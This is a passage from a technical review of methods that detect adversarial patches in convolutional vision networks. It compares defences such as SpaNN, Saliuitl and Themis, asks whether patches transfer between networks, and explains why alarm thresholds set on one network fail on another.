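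The method also works with fewer cut-offs. On ImageNet with one patch, accuracy was 93.4% with 4 cut-offs, 95.8% with 10 and 96.6% with 20. Using 50 raised accuracy only to 96.9% on ImageNet and lowered it from 95.7% to 92.7% on Pascal VOC, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting. They recommend 10 as a compromise because computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cut-offs.

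### Saliuitl: repair only after an alarm

SpaNN raises an alarm but doesn't change the network's output. *Saliuitl*, presented by the same researchers at the CVPR conference in 2025, adds a repair stage. Its score uses the same four curves, taken from the network's first pooling layer. If the score is below the alarm threshold, Saliuitl returns the network's output unchanged.

After an alarm, Saliuitl goes through the cut-offs again, this time from high to low. At each one it finds the pixels that feed the clustered important neurons, fills them in from the surrounding image, and runs the network again. The filled area grows as the cut-off falls. For a classifier, it stops when the label changes. For an object detector, it adds any newly visible objects to the output and continues. In both cases it stops if the important neurons would cover half the image.

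Patches seldom appear in front of most cameras, so a defence that alters clean images does more harm than good. Byrd Victorica and colleagues therefore report both the share of successful attacks that a method reverses and the share of clean images on which it spoils the output. With one patch on ImageNet, Saliuitl reversed 88.7% of successful attacks and spoiled the output on 0.7% of clean images. Its rates were 97.4% and 0.1% on CIFAR-10, and 59.1% and 1.5% on INRIA. Themis did slightly better on ImageNet (92.9% and 0.4%) but reversed only 22.7% of the attacks on INRIA. With four patches on ImageNet, Saliuitl still reversed 84.4% of the attacks, while Themis reversed 9.5%.

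The shape of the patch affects Saliuitl more than the number of patches does. With triangular patches on ImageNet, it reversed only 50.7% of successful attacks and spoiled 6.1% of clean outputs. The researchers suspect that a convolutional network's square filters blur a triangle's outline in the feature map. All these rates come from the best of 100 alarm thresholds, chosen separately for each test, so they don't show how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

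### Activations alone, or a changed output?

The methods differ in whether an alarm depends on the network's answer:

| Method | Where it measures | What the defender must supply | Must covering a region change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNeuron | One layer | Clean images | No |
| FPDA | One layer | A cut-off computed in advance | No |
| Themis | First layer and output | The largest expected patch size | Yes |
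| Z-Mask | Shallow and deep layers | Clean images and example patches | No |
| SpaNN | First layer | Clean images and example patches | No |
| Saliuitl | First pooling layer | Clean images and example patches | Only for repair |

Checking the output helps to prevent false alarms. A striped awning may activate the first layer as strongly as a patch does, but if the network gives the same answer with the awning covered, Themis raises no alarm. A method that doesn't check the output has to distinguish the awning from a patch by their activations alone. Themis can still raise a false alarm, because the region with the strongest activations in a clean photograph may be the object the network is meant to recognise, and covering that would change the answer too.

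The check also takes time, since every candidate requires another run of the network. When Han and colleagues applied Themis to every frame of a video, it took 3.3 times as long as an undefended object detector. A version that searched for patches in only a tenth of the frames, and estimated their movement in between, reduced the extra time to between 15% and 25%. HyperNeuron needs no extra runs, and with two settings together it added 0.86 milliseconds to the 1.18 that ResNet-50 took per image.

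More fundamentally, Themis can't report a patch that leaves the network's answer unchanged, however strongly the patch activates the first layer. Jedi, which searches the image itself for suspicious regions, has the same limit. The other methods can report such a patch, but only if it still activates the layers they measure. If over-activation from harmless patches fades with depth, as the Z-Mask heatmaps suggest, a score from the last block, like HyperNeuron's, may miss failed attacks that a first-layer score would catch.

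## Does a patch made on one network leave a detectable trace in another?

A patch made on one network probably does leave a detectable trace in another in most cases, though few experiments test this directly. To do so, researchers would paste patches optimised on one convolutional network into photographs, then compute an anomaly score from a different convolutional network's activations on those photographs. They would include patches that failed to fool the second network, and take the unpatched photographs from the same collection as the patched ones. Most of the published evidence fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

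### Whole-image noise from other networks

Co and colleagues ran such a test on HyperNeuron, but with faint noise instead of patches. They computed noise patterns on three source networks, each pattern meant to work on any photograph, and added them to ImageNet photographs shown to an ordinary ResNet-50. One source was a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The other two were ResNet-50s. One was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that makes networks rely on shapes more than textures, and the other was trained on both datasets.

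HyperNeuron detected the noise from all three sources well, though the paper gives the AUCs only as plotted curves. It detected noise made on the target itself with an AUC of 0.95 when each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255. Co and colleagues found the result for the other sources surprising and suggest that a shared architecture or shared training data may explain it. Each source shared at least one of these with the target, since VGG16 was trained on the same photographs and the other two had the same architecture. The test therefore doesn't show how well HyperNeuron detects noise from a source that shares neither.

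The result is also hard to extend to patches. The HyperNeuron setting that detected this noise misses nearly all patches, and the setting that works for patches was tested only on patches made on ResNet-50 itself. Co and colleagues also found that noise that fooled the network less often tended to be harder to detect. If the same is true of patches, the ones that transfer badly would also be the hardest to detect.

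### Printed patches made for three object detectors

APRICOT, the collection of printed patches on which Z-Mask reached AUCs of 0.986 and 0.987, is closer to the case in question. To make it, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) optimised 20 patches on each of three object detectors (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD) so that the detector would report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers then photographed the printed patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors. Each of the 1,011 photographs contains one patch, which usually fills about 2% of the picture.

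Rossolini and colleagues don't split their AUCs by source network. But they took their object detectors from PyTorch's library, and the patches came from networks in TensorFlow's. Networks with the same name in the two libraries generally have separately trained weights, so probably none of the patches had been optimised on the exact network tested. If so, the whole test concerns transfer, although about a third of the patches only had to transfer to a closely related network.

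The missing split also matters less than one might expect. Because the AUC compares random pairs of patched and clean images, the overall AUC is an average over the source networks, weighted by their shares of the patched images. If $A$ is the overall AUC, and source $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the patched images and has an AUC of $A_k$, then

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad A_k \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{w_k}$$

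because no other source can have an AUC above 1. SSD supplied the fewest photographs, 331 of the 1,011, a share of 0.327. With an overall AUC of 0.986 on Faster R-CNN, the AUC for SSD's patches can't be below 1 − 0.014/0.327, or 0.957, provided the test used the whole collection. The limits for the other two sources are slightly higher.

The same arithmetic gives a rough lower bound on AUC for patches that failed. On Braunegg and colleagues' own Faster R-CNN, only 38% of the photographed patches caused a false detection. If 62% also failed on the PyTorch version, Z-Mask's AUC on those failures was at least 0.977. HyperNeuron's overall AUC on the same network was 0.975, so under the same assumption its AUC on the failures was at least 0.96. Rossolini and colleagues computed HyperNeuron's score from the deepest layer they used, so failed patches seem to leave a trace in that layer too.

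But the clean images came from a different dataset, COCO, which could inflate all of these figures. A fair comparison needs photographs of the same scenes without the patch, and APRICOT has none. The results cover only two target networks. Rossolini and colleagues left out SSD because it shrinks its input so much that the patches occupied only a few pixels and lost their adversarial effect.

Braunegg and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed collections. They ran a Faster R-CNN that they had not used to make any of the patches, and scored each detected object instead of the whole image. One score measured how unusual the network's internal features were for an object of the predicted class. The other measured how much the predicted class varied over several runs, each with a random half of the activations in a late layer switched off. Both scores separated the 273 false detections caused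 by patches from the other detections in the same photographs.

This is good evidence that a transferred patch leaves a trace when it works. The method can't assess patches that caused no detection, and at least 600 of the 873 test photographs contained such a patch. Braunegg and colleagues also warn that the network's ordinary mistakes confound the result. A false detection may have unusual features even when no patch caused it.

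### Patches made on three small classifiers

An appendix to the SpaNN paper comes closest to the clean test. Byrd Victorica and colleagues took the "electric guitar" pattern from ImageNet-Patch, made on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and pasted it into photographs given to ResNet-50. They had trained SpaNN on a different patch, made on YOLOv3. The guitar pattern changed ResNet-50's prediction on only 21.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 8.8% of those from CIFAR-10, so it was ineffective in most of the patched images. The clean and patched images came from the same collections.

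Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that SpaNN still performed well whether each photograph had one, two or four copies of the pattern. In most cases it also beat NAPGuard, a patch detector that examines only the image, not the defended network. The paper gives only ROC curves, without AUCs, and tests one pattern on one target. Still, the experiment shows that a patch made on other networks can leave a usable trace in a convolutional network's first layer, even if it usually fails to fool that network.

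Kumar and Agarwal tested all ten ImageNet-Patch patterns with a different kind of patch detector. They ran the photographs through VGG16 and ViT, a transformer, and trained simple classifiers on each network's features to tell clean images from patched ones. They trained each classifier on only one pattern, then tested it on new photographs with either the same pattern (seen) or the other nine (unseen). The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy, averaged over the ten training patterns. Some of these averages are calculated from their rounded results.

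| Network supplying the features | Photographs | Seen pattern | Unseen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9% | 69.3% |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8% | 79.9% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5% | 76.9% |

With equal numbers of clean and patched images, guessing would score 50%. An AdaBoost classifier did even better than the linear one on seen patterns with VGG16's features, at 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet, but worse on unseen patterns.

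All ten patterns came from the same three source networks, so an "unseen" patch is a new pattern from one of those networks. VGG16 and ViT were not among them, so every figure in the table is for transferred patches. The results on seen patches are less impressive than they look, because a classifier trained on a thousand pictures of one patch should learn to recognise it whether or not it is adversarial. Kumar and Agarwal did not run the same test with an ordinary picture or a random pattern in place of the patch.

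The results on unseen patterns are lower but more informative. After training on one of the patterns, the VGG16 classifier averaged only 59% on the others in COCO photographs and 57% in ImageNet photographs, so what it had learned hardly applied to them. SpaNN may generalise better because it discards most information about a patch's appearance and keeps only how the strong activations cluster.

ViT is the clearest case of a patch leaving a trace without having much effect. The patches rarely fooled it, yet a previously seen pattern was detectable in its features about 97% of the time. But ViT is a transformer, so this doesn't settle whether the same holds for convolutional targets.

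### Patches that fail

SpaNN's main experiments compare effective and ineffective patches directly. The table shows the share of all images, clean and patched, that each method judged correctly in tests with one patch per object or photograph. Each cell gives the figure for effective patches first, then the figure for ineffective ones.

| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, YOLOv2 | 90.2% / 92.1% | 87.9% / 81.8% | 68.9% / 50.9% |
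| Pascal VOC, YOLOv2 | 86.1% / 84.8% | 80.5% / 75.0% | 65.2% / 53.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 96.7% / 96.4% | 97.7% / 59.2% | 89.1% / 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 98.8% / 98.5% | 95.0% / 58.7% | 90.2% / 50.3% |

SpaNN's accuracy barely changes because its score does not use the network's prediction. Themis and Jedi flag an image only if covering a region changes that prediction, which seldom happens when the patch did not affect it.

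When half the images are clean, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of clean images that raise no alarm. A method that never raises an alarm therefore scores 50%. If Themis had no false alarms on ImageNet, its 59.2% accuracy means it caught about 18% of the ineffective patches. Each percentage point of false alarms would raise that estimate by one point.

Themis loses much less on YOLOv2, probably because an object detector returns many boxes, and covering a large area can change one of them even if the patch hid nobody. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also count a patch as ineffective if the network still finds every object it found in the clean image, so a patch that only added a false box would count as ineffective even though covering it could change the output.

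The two ResNet-50 tests are only indirect evidence about transfer, since their patches were made on ResNet-50 itself.

The YOLOv2 tests may be more direct. Their patch, a picture of a princess, comes from *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023), which optimised patches through an image generator to keep them looking like ordinary pictures. The paper's results appear to list the princess as a patch made on YOLOv4. If so, SpaNN's tests on INRIA and Pascal VOC measured the trace of a YOLOv4 patch in YOLOv2.

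The patch fooled YOLOv2 on only 23% of the INRIA photographs, which fits this reading. Lin and colleagues' matrix also shows poor transfer between these two networks. With YOLOv2's mAP on clean photographs set to 100%, a patch made on YOLOv2 itself lowered it to 11.6%, one made on YOLOv4 to 53.5%, and an unoptimised patch to 62.7%. If this reading is right, SpaNN's 92.1% on ineffective patches came from a transferred patch that did little more than cover part of the person.

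### Unusual content or adversarial effect?

A patch might leave a trace because it looks unusual. Bright colours and sharp edges activate many filters in any network. If this explains the trace, a defender can expect to notice patches from any source network, but also to get false alarms from harmless objects such as striped awnings. Alternatively, the trace might consist of the activations that push the network towards a wrong answer. An alarm would then be a better sign of danger, but a patch that fails to push the network this way would tend to go unnoticed.

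Methods such as SpaNN use first-layer activations, which later layers do not affect. If two networks had identical first layers, SpaNN would therefore compute the same score for both, even if the patch fooled only one of them. The first-layer trace depends on the image's content and the network's first-layer filters. It should also carry over well between networks, because early layers tend to be the most alike, as Klause and Bunzel found for ImageNet networks.

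Deeper traces are harder to interpret. One argument for the adversarial effect is that patches which do more damage also cause more over-activation, as Rossolini and colleagues observed. But damage and visibility can rise together for a simpler reason. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, built a patch detector that doesn't use the defended network's activations at all. It subtracts a denoised copy of the image from the original, and a small trained network examines what is left. They attacked a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and varied how far the patch could change each pixel value:

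| Largest change to a pixel value | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.9% | 0.934 |
| 16/255 | 25.6% | 0.982 |
| 64/255 | 62.8% | 0.9995 |
| Unlimited | 82.2% | 0.9999 |

The more effective patches were easier to detect, even though the patch detector had no access to the network's responses. Larger pixel changes made the patches both more harmful and more conspicuous, and could produce a correlation between damage and over-activation in the same way. Rossolini and colleagues' correlation is also partly built into their test. They made their weaker patches by changing the optimisation to reward low over-activation in shallow layers and give less weight to the attack, so damage and over-activation were bound to fall together.

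Controls with random patterns give better evidence. Braunegg and colleagues trained versions of Faster R-CNN to find patches in photographs. Some versions learned from adversarial patches pasted into COCO images, and others from squares and other shapes filled with random noise. They then tested all of them on APRICOT, and this time they split the results by source network:

| Trained to find | Training patches | Average precision | Faster R-CNN patches found | RetinaNet patches found | SSD patches found |
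|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and ordinary objects | Adversarial | 0.943 | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Patches and ordinary objects | Random noise | 0.936 | 98.7% | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| Patches only | Adversarial | 0.739 | 89.3% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| Patches only | Random noise | 0.478 | 69.6% | 56.2% | 87.2% |

When training included ordinary objects, a network trained without adversarial patches still found nearly all of them, whichever network they came from, so shape, colour and texture were enough to detect them. The version trained only on patches did much better with adversarial examples, so optimised patterns must have something that random noise lacks. That difference could still be one of appearance, since these networks were trained to recognise patches as objects and nobody measured whether the patches fooled them.

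In the same experiments, ordinary objects were sometimes mistaken for patches, and the most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured things. Braunegg and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses small pieces of an image and reconstructs them. They treated a poor reconstruction as suspicious, but foliage also triggered false alarms. These findings were incidental, and a proper natural-object control would paste ordinary pictures into the photographs at the size and position of the patches and count the alarms.

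Z-Mask's published results imply that it raises alarms on some random patches, although Rossolini and colleagues don't report how many. Z-Mask alters an image only after an alarm, so if a network's performance on a set of images changes, Z-Mask must have raised alarms on some of them. On images with a random patch, it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.308 to 0.301 and the score of DDRNet, a segmentation network, from 0.761 to 0.731. On clean images, Faster R-CNN's mAP stayed at 0.357 and DDRNet's score at 0.778.

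The best evidence for the adversarial effect is still their heatmaps, in which over-activation from a random patch faded before the deep layers. HyperNeuron's results on APRICOT seem to conflict with this, since its deep-layer score detected patches that probably failed in most photographs. The difference between the two collections may have helped it detect them, but a failed patch may also have affected the network without changing its answer, as the top-five rates for ImageNet-Patch suggest. Comparing effective patches with ineffective ones therefore can't separate the influence of a patch's content from its adversarial effect in the deep layers.

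Kumar and Agarwal kept the patches the same but added random noise to the photographs, which raised the patches' success on VGG-16 from 11.7% to about 39%. The accuracy of the linear classifier with VGG-16's features fell slightly on seen patterns, from about 98% to between 95% and 96%. If the trace came mainly from the adversarial effect, the patches might have become easier to detect. The result is only weak evidence that the trace comes from the patches' content, because the noise also disturbed the features of the clean images.

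A patch's content can be unusual without looking unusual to a person. Lin and colleagues tested a natural-looking patch against SAC, a defence trained to recognise and remove noise-like patches. SAC raised YOLOv2's mAP from 2.7% to 24.5% under an older, garish patch, but left it at 11.6% under theirs. When the princess patch was effective on INRIA, NAPGuard classified only 65.9% of images correctly, compared with SpaNN's 90.2%. First-layer activations can evidently reveal a patch that some image-based methods miss, but less reliably than they reveal a garish one, as SpaNN was less accurate with the princess patch on Pascal VOC.

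The evidence suggests that the shallow trace comes mainly from content. For deep layers, a mixture seems most likely, but the evidence for this is a handful of heatmaps and some tests with other weaknesses.

### Crossing every source with every target

None of these studies reports a detection AUC for every pairing of source and target networks. A matrix of these values would show directly whether a patch made on one network can be detected in another. With suitable controls, it would also help separate content from effect.

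An experimenter would choose a set of convolutional networks and optimise several patches on each. They would paste every patch into the same photographs, at the same size and positions, and run every network on the results. Each target network $j$ would have its own patch detector, with a clean baseline computed from other photographs. If $s_j$ is its anomaly score, the entry for source $i$ and target $j$ is

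$$A_{ij} = \Pr\big[s_j(x_p) > s_j(x')\big]$$

where $x_p$ is a random photograph containing a patch from source $i$, and $x'$ is a random clean photograph from the same collection.

In each row of the matrix, the patches stay the same while their effect changes from one target to the next. Some patches will be conspicuous everywhere, and some patch detectors will be better than others, so the raw entries need adjusting for both. Subtracting the row average and the column average, then adding back the overall average, leaves the part that depends on the particular pairing:

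$$r_{ij} = A_{ij} - \bar{A}_{i\cdot} - \bar{A}_{\cdot j} + \bar{A}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Suppose patches from network A have an AUC of 0.98 on A and 0.90 on B, while patches from B have 0.88 on A and 0.96 on B. The averages are 0.94 for patches from A, 0.92 for patches from B, and 0.93 for each tested network and overall. After accounting for these averages, the remainder is +0.04 when a patch is tested on its source network and −0.04 when it is tested on the other. If adversarial effect contributes to the trace, the remainders should be larger for pairings in which the patches fool the target more often. If only content matters, they should be close to zero, apart from differences in how the networks' filters respond to particular colours and textures.

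The controls would include random noise, pictures of ordinary objects, and patterns with the same colours as the optimised patches in a random layout. The two explanations predict different results for them, as these invented AUCs illustrate:

| What the experimenter pastes in | If content causes the trace | If adversarial effect causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised on the target | 0.97 | 0.97 |
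| Patch from another network that fools the target | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Patch from another network that barely affects the target | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Same colours in a random layout | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experimenter should compute one score from the first layer and another from a late layer, since a patch's trace is probably easier to detect in one than in the other. They should also record both whether the target's predicted class changed and how far the patch moved its output, for instance by the change in the probability of the correct class. This would distinguish patches that narrowly failed from patches that had no effect.

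## Why does an alarm threshold set on one network misfire on another?

A patch that leaves a clear trace in the target network can still go undetected if the alarm threshold is too high. An anomaly score has no fixed unit. Most of the patch detectors described above compute it from a network's activations, which can be ten times higher in one network than in another on the same kind of photograph.

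### Thresholds measured on five networks

*EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) computed the same anomaly score on five ImageNet networks. An image's score was the highest value found after averaging the activations over all channels at each position in a layer. The paper set each network's alarm threshold at the score that 95% of clean images do not exceed, which should give each network a false-positive rate of about 5%.

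| Network | Threshold, first layer | Threshold, second layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.08 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.08 | 1.22 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.81 | 7.41 |
| VGG-16 | 1.55 | 4.48 |
| Inception-V3 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

The first-layer thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten. If a defender used ResNet-50's threshold on Inception-V3, a patch would raise an alarm only if it scored ten times the level that 95% of Inception-V3's clean images stay below. If the defender used Inception-V3's threshold on ResNet-50, most clean images might raise an alarm. Zhong and colleagues tested each network only with its own threshold, so the exact effect of swapping them is unknown.

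The score detected most patches well on all five networks, but each network needed a different threshold. Zhong and colleagues optimised patches covering 6% of the image on each network, and tried to detect all of them with each network's first layer. They call the results detection rates, but the figures match the F-scores in their text (which combine precision and recall) only if they are the share of all images, clean and patched, that the method judged correctly. On that reading, the method caught over 99% of the patches in 18 of 20 combinations of source network and detecting network. These combinations exclude the patches made on MobileNet-V2, which were harder to detect on every network.

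### Two networks with the same AUC

An invented example shows how many errors a threshold set on one network can cause on another. Suppose that clean and patched images each have normally distributed scores on two networks. On network A, clean images have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and patched images have mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.7. On network B, clean images have mean 3.1 and standard deviation 0.9, and patched images have mean 7.6 and standard deviation 1.26. The AUC is 0.998 on both networks.

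A normal distribution has 1% of its values more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate are therefore

$$t_A = 2.0 + 2.326 \times 0.5 = 3.16, \qquad t_B = 3.1 + 2.326 \times 0.9 = 5.19$$

| Alarm threshold | A: clean images flagged | A: patches caught | B: clean images flagged | B: patches caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 (set on A) | 1% | 97% | 47% | over 99.9% |
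| 5.19 (set on B) | almost none | 16% | 1% | 97% |

One of these mistakes is much easier to notice than the other. With A's threshold on B, a camera that takes 10,000 ordinary pictures a day raises about 4,700 false alarms, which someone will notice on the first day. The system raises few alarms when B's threshold is used on A, so it seems to work, but it misses five patches out of six. Using a single threshold for both networks doesn't solve the problem, because keeping false positives at or below 1% on both requires a threshold of at least 5.19, which catches only 16% of the patches on A.

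The AUC can't be used to predict this problem because it doesn't show where a good threshold lies. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) make the same point in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. *Out-of-distribution detection* aims to identify images unlike those a network was trained on. Most of the evidence on how its settings vary between networks is only indirectly relevant to patches, but its methods use activations and thresholds in much the same way as patch detectors.

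One study compared ODIN and SNGP, two systems for detecting unfamiliar images, both trained on CIFAR-10. With LSUN photographs as the unfamiliar images, the AUC was 0.979 for ODIN and 0.991 for SNGP. The study also reported the area under the curve of false-positive rate against threshold, which equals the average clean score when scores lie between 0 and 1. That average was 0.45 for ODIN and 0.03 for SNGP. A reasonable threshold for ODIN was around 0.55, while SNGP's clean scores were concentrated near 0. The two systems use different scoring formulas as well as different networks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the networks.

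### Why activations differ in scale

The scale of a layer's activations is partly arbitrary. Suppose a layer replaces negative totals with zero, as most convolutional layers do. Multiplying all its weights and offsets by 10 makes its activations ten times larger. Dividing the next layer's weights by 10 then cancels the change, so the network gives the same answer to every photograph as before. The rescaled network is exactly as easy to fool with any patch as the original, but a score based on the first layer's raw activations needs a threshold ten times higher.

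Many networks also contain *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel using its mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$ over training images:

$$a' = \gamma_c\,\frac{a - m_c}{\sqrt{v_c + \epsilon}} + \beta_c$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ during training. The scale of the activations before normalisation hardly affects the network's output, since the division cancels it. Their scale after normalisation depends on the learned $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, which differ between networks. A defender who measures just before normalisation on one network and just after it on another may therefore get very different scores, even if both places are called "the first layer".

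Some newer networks create a worse problem because they don't replace negative totals with zero. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested ASH-S, a method that depends on the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones. With activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio for the top two is 8/7, or 1.14. With 4, 3, −4 and −5, it is −2/7, which breaks the method's assumption that the ratio is at least 1. ASH-S had an AUC of 0.90 on ResNet-50, 0.56 on EfficientNet-B0 and 0.27 on ConvNeXt-B. An AUC of 0.27 means that the score usually ranks the two groups the wrong way round, so moving the threshold can't fix it. Of the ten high-scoring ImageNet networks that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have final activations that are never negative. Patch detectors that sum activations over channels could have a similar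 problem on networks with negative activations, because the negative values would cancel part of a patch's signal.

### Depth, channels and resolution

Thresholds vary between layers of one network about as much as they vary between networks. On VGG-16, Zhong and colleagues' thresholds for the first four convolutional layers were 1.55, 4.48, 2.91 and 7.59. Between the first and second layers tested, the threshold nearly tripled on VGG-16 but fell to about an eighth of its value on ResNet-50, so a defender can't apply a general correction for depth.

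The number of channels in a layer affects the right threshold, and how it does so depends on the score. A score that sums activations over channels, as SpaNN's feature map does, tends to grow with their number. Averaging prevents this growth, but an average over more channels varies less from image to image. Suppose a defender averages z-scores over all the channels of a layer, and the channels vary independently. With 64 channels, the average has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the threshold for 1% false positives is 0.29. With 2,048 channels, the threshold is 0.05. Real channels are correlated, so the actual gap would be smaller.

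Scores that count unusual activations depend on how many values the layer has. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues) counts, among other things, how many values in a layer lie more than one standard deviation from their channel's clean average. The method looks for faint noise rather than patches, in a layer with 640 channels of 64 positions each, or 40,960 values. If the values were normally distributed, a clean image would have about 13,000 outside that range. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of 49 positions, so the same calculation gives about 32,000, and any threshold on the raw count that suited the first network would flag every clean image on the second. The clean baseline can't be reused either, because it consists of 640 channel averages and the new layer has 2,048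 channels.

Input resolution has a similar effect on scores that take a maximum. The first layer of VGG-16 has 224 by 224 positions, four times as many as ResNet-50's 112 by 112. If each position on a clean image had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding some level, and positions were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded it would be 12% on the smaller grid and 39% on the larger. Neighbouring positions are far from independent, so the real difference is smaller, but the larger grid is still more likely to exceed the level. The same effect occurs when a defender runs a single network at two resolutions. Resolution also changes the size of the patch. SSD shrinks its input, which left the APRICOT patches only a few pixels wide.

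### Standardised scores and the tail

One solution is to standardise each network's scores by subtracting its clean mean and dividing by its clean standard deviation. This works in the invented example because B's scores have the same distribution as A's scores multiplied by 1.8 and reduced by 0.5, so standardising makes the two distributions identical. A threshold of 2.326 then gives 1% false positives and catches 97% of the patches on both networks.

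It works there because the distributions have the same shape. The mean and standard deviation describe where most clean scores lie, while the false-positive rate depends on the few highest ones, the *tail* of the distribution. Suppose a third network, C, has the same clean mean and standard deviation as B, but its scores have a long upper tail (an exponential distribution). Its standardised scores exceed a level $k$ with probability $e^{-(k+1)}$, so a defender who assumes a normal distribution gets more false alarms than intended:

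| Intended false-positive rate | Standardised threshold | Actual rate on C |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 7.1% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.9% |

The relative error grows as the defender aims for fewer false alarms. At an intended rate of 5%, C produces 1.4 times as many as planned, and at 0.01% almost 90 times as many. This is a problem because patches are rare, so a practical system needs a low rate. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that the false-positive rate at a standardised threshold $k$ is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 16% for $k = 2.326$.

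Patch detectors' scores on clean images plausibly have long tails, because many detectors use the largest activations in an image, and a few clean photographs contain harmless things, such as striped awnings, that activate some filters very strongly. How strongly depends on the filters, so the same awning may produce an extreme score on one network and an ordinary one on another. New kinds of images can also change the clean scores. In tests on a vision transformer, *VoteAlign* (2026) reports that one method had a false-positive rate of 57% on satellite photographs when its threshold came from another image collection, and 0.2% when the threshold was set for satellite photographs.

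### Settings inside the score

A saliency threshold set on one network can also fail on another, and this is harder to fix than a wrong alarm threshold because the scores themselves change and the AUC may fall. With a wrong alarm threshold, the AUC stays the same and the defender only has to move the threshold.

We can estimate the size of the effect from the results in *ReAct* (2021), another method for spotting unfamiliar images. It caps the activations just before the final classification so that no single one can dominate. On ResNet-50, a cap of 1.00 gave an AUC of 0.93 and a cap of 0.50 gave 0.74. Doubling those activations in a copy of ResNet-50 and halving the weights that follow would leave its answers unchanged, but a cap of 1.00 on the copy would do what a cap of 0.50 did on the original. A defender who kept the cap at 1.00 would therefore lose 19 points of AUC, and changing the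 alarm threshold would not recover them.

Researchers choose such settings separately for each network. *HAct* (2023) treats activations below a cut-off as practically zero. For convolutional layers, it set the cut-off at 0.001 on ResNet-50 and 0.1 on MobileNet-V2. A cut-off of 0.1 would have made no sense in ResNet-50's first layer, where many activations never reached that value.

Setting the threshold relative to a network's own activations corrects for differences in their scale, but not in the shape of their distribution. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) caps activations at a percentile of their values on familiar images. The best percentile was 15 for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, 35 for MobileNet-V2 and 52 for DenseNet-121. The number of channels can't be the whole reason, since the two ResNets share a best percentile even though ResNet-50 has four times as many channels in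 the layer where activations are capped.

SpaNN and Themis set the threshold at a fraction β of the largest activation in the image, which also cancels the scale. But the number of activations that reach the threshold separates clean from patched images only at some values of β. Byrd Victorica and colleagues showed this on ResNet-50 by varying β from 0 to 1, using 3,334 ImageNet photographs and three patched versions of each (with one, two and four patches). They found the same when they counted regions with high entropy, the measure of pixel disorder that Jedi uses.

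They conclude that the best saliency threshold depends on the data, the network or the attack, and that defenders have to adjust it when the network changes. The sweep supports only part of this, because it covers one network and one collection of photographs. It is reasonable to infer from the results for other methods that the best value differs between networks, but the sweep didn't test this.

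The choice of layer and statistic can matter even more than the threshold. Co and colleagues found that HyperNeuron needed different settings for whole-image noise and for patches on the same ResNet-50. The noise setting missed nearly all the patches. The patch setting also missed nearly all the noise attacks, which succeeded 80.3% of the time with no defence, 78.9% with the patch setting and 14.4% with the noise setting. They had set the threshold for 5% false positives in every case, so the method missed these attacks even though the thresholds were correct for clean images. On a YOLOv3 network that finds advertisements on web pages, the layers that worked almost perfectly against noise were 7, 13, 19 and 39, which have no exact counterparts in ResNet-50.

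In that comparison the attack changed along with the network. Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of the network better by using the same score and patches throughout. For patches made on MobileNet-V2, their accuracy figures imply that the score detected about 82% at VGG-16's first layer, nearly all at its second, and only 16% at its fourth. On ResNet-50, it detected about 74% at the first layer and 5% at the second one tested, which was no more than the share of clean images it flagged there. A defender who chose the second layer because it worked best on VGG-16 would have had almost no protection against these patches on ResNet-50, even after setting a new threshold that gave the right number of false alarms.

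## How is an alarm threshold set for each network?

A defender can easily collect clean images from the camera, but someone has to make the patched ones. Methods for setting an alarm threshold therefore differ mainly in whether they need patched images, and also in what they guarantee about false alarms.

### A quantile of clean scores

The simplest method needs only clean images. The defender chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, computes the anomaly scores of clean images on the new network, and sets the threshold at the matching quantile. Zhong and colleagues did this for their five networks, using the 95% quantile for a rate of 5%. The method doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so a long upper tail doesn't distort the false-positive rate as it does when the threshold is based on the mean and standard deviation.

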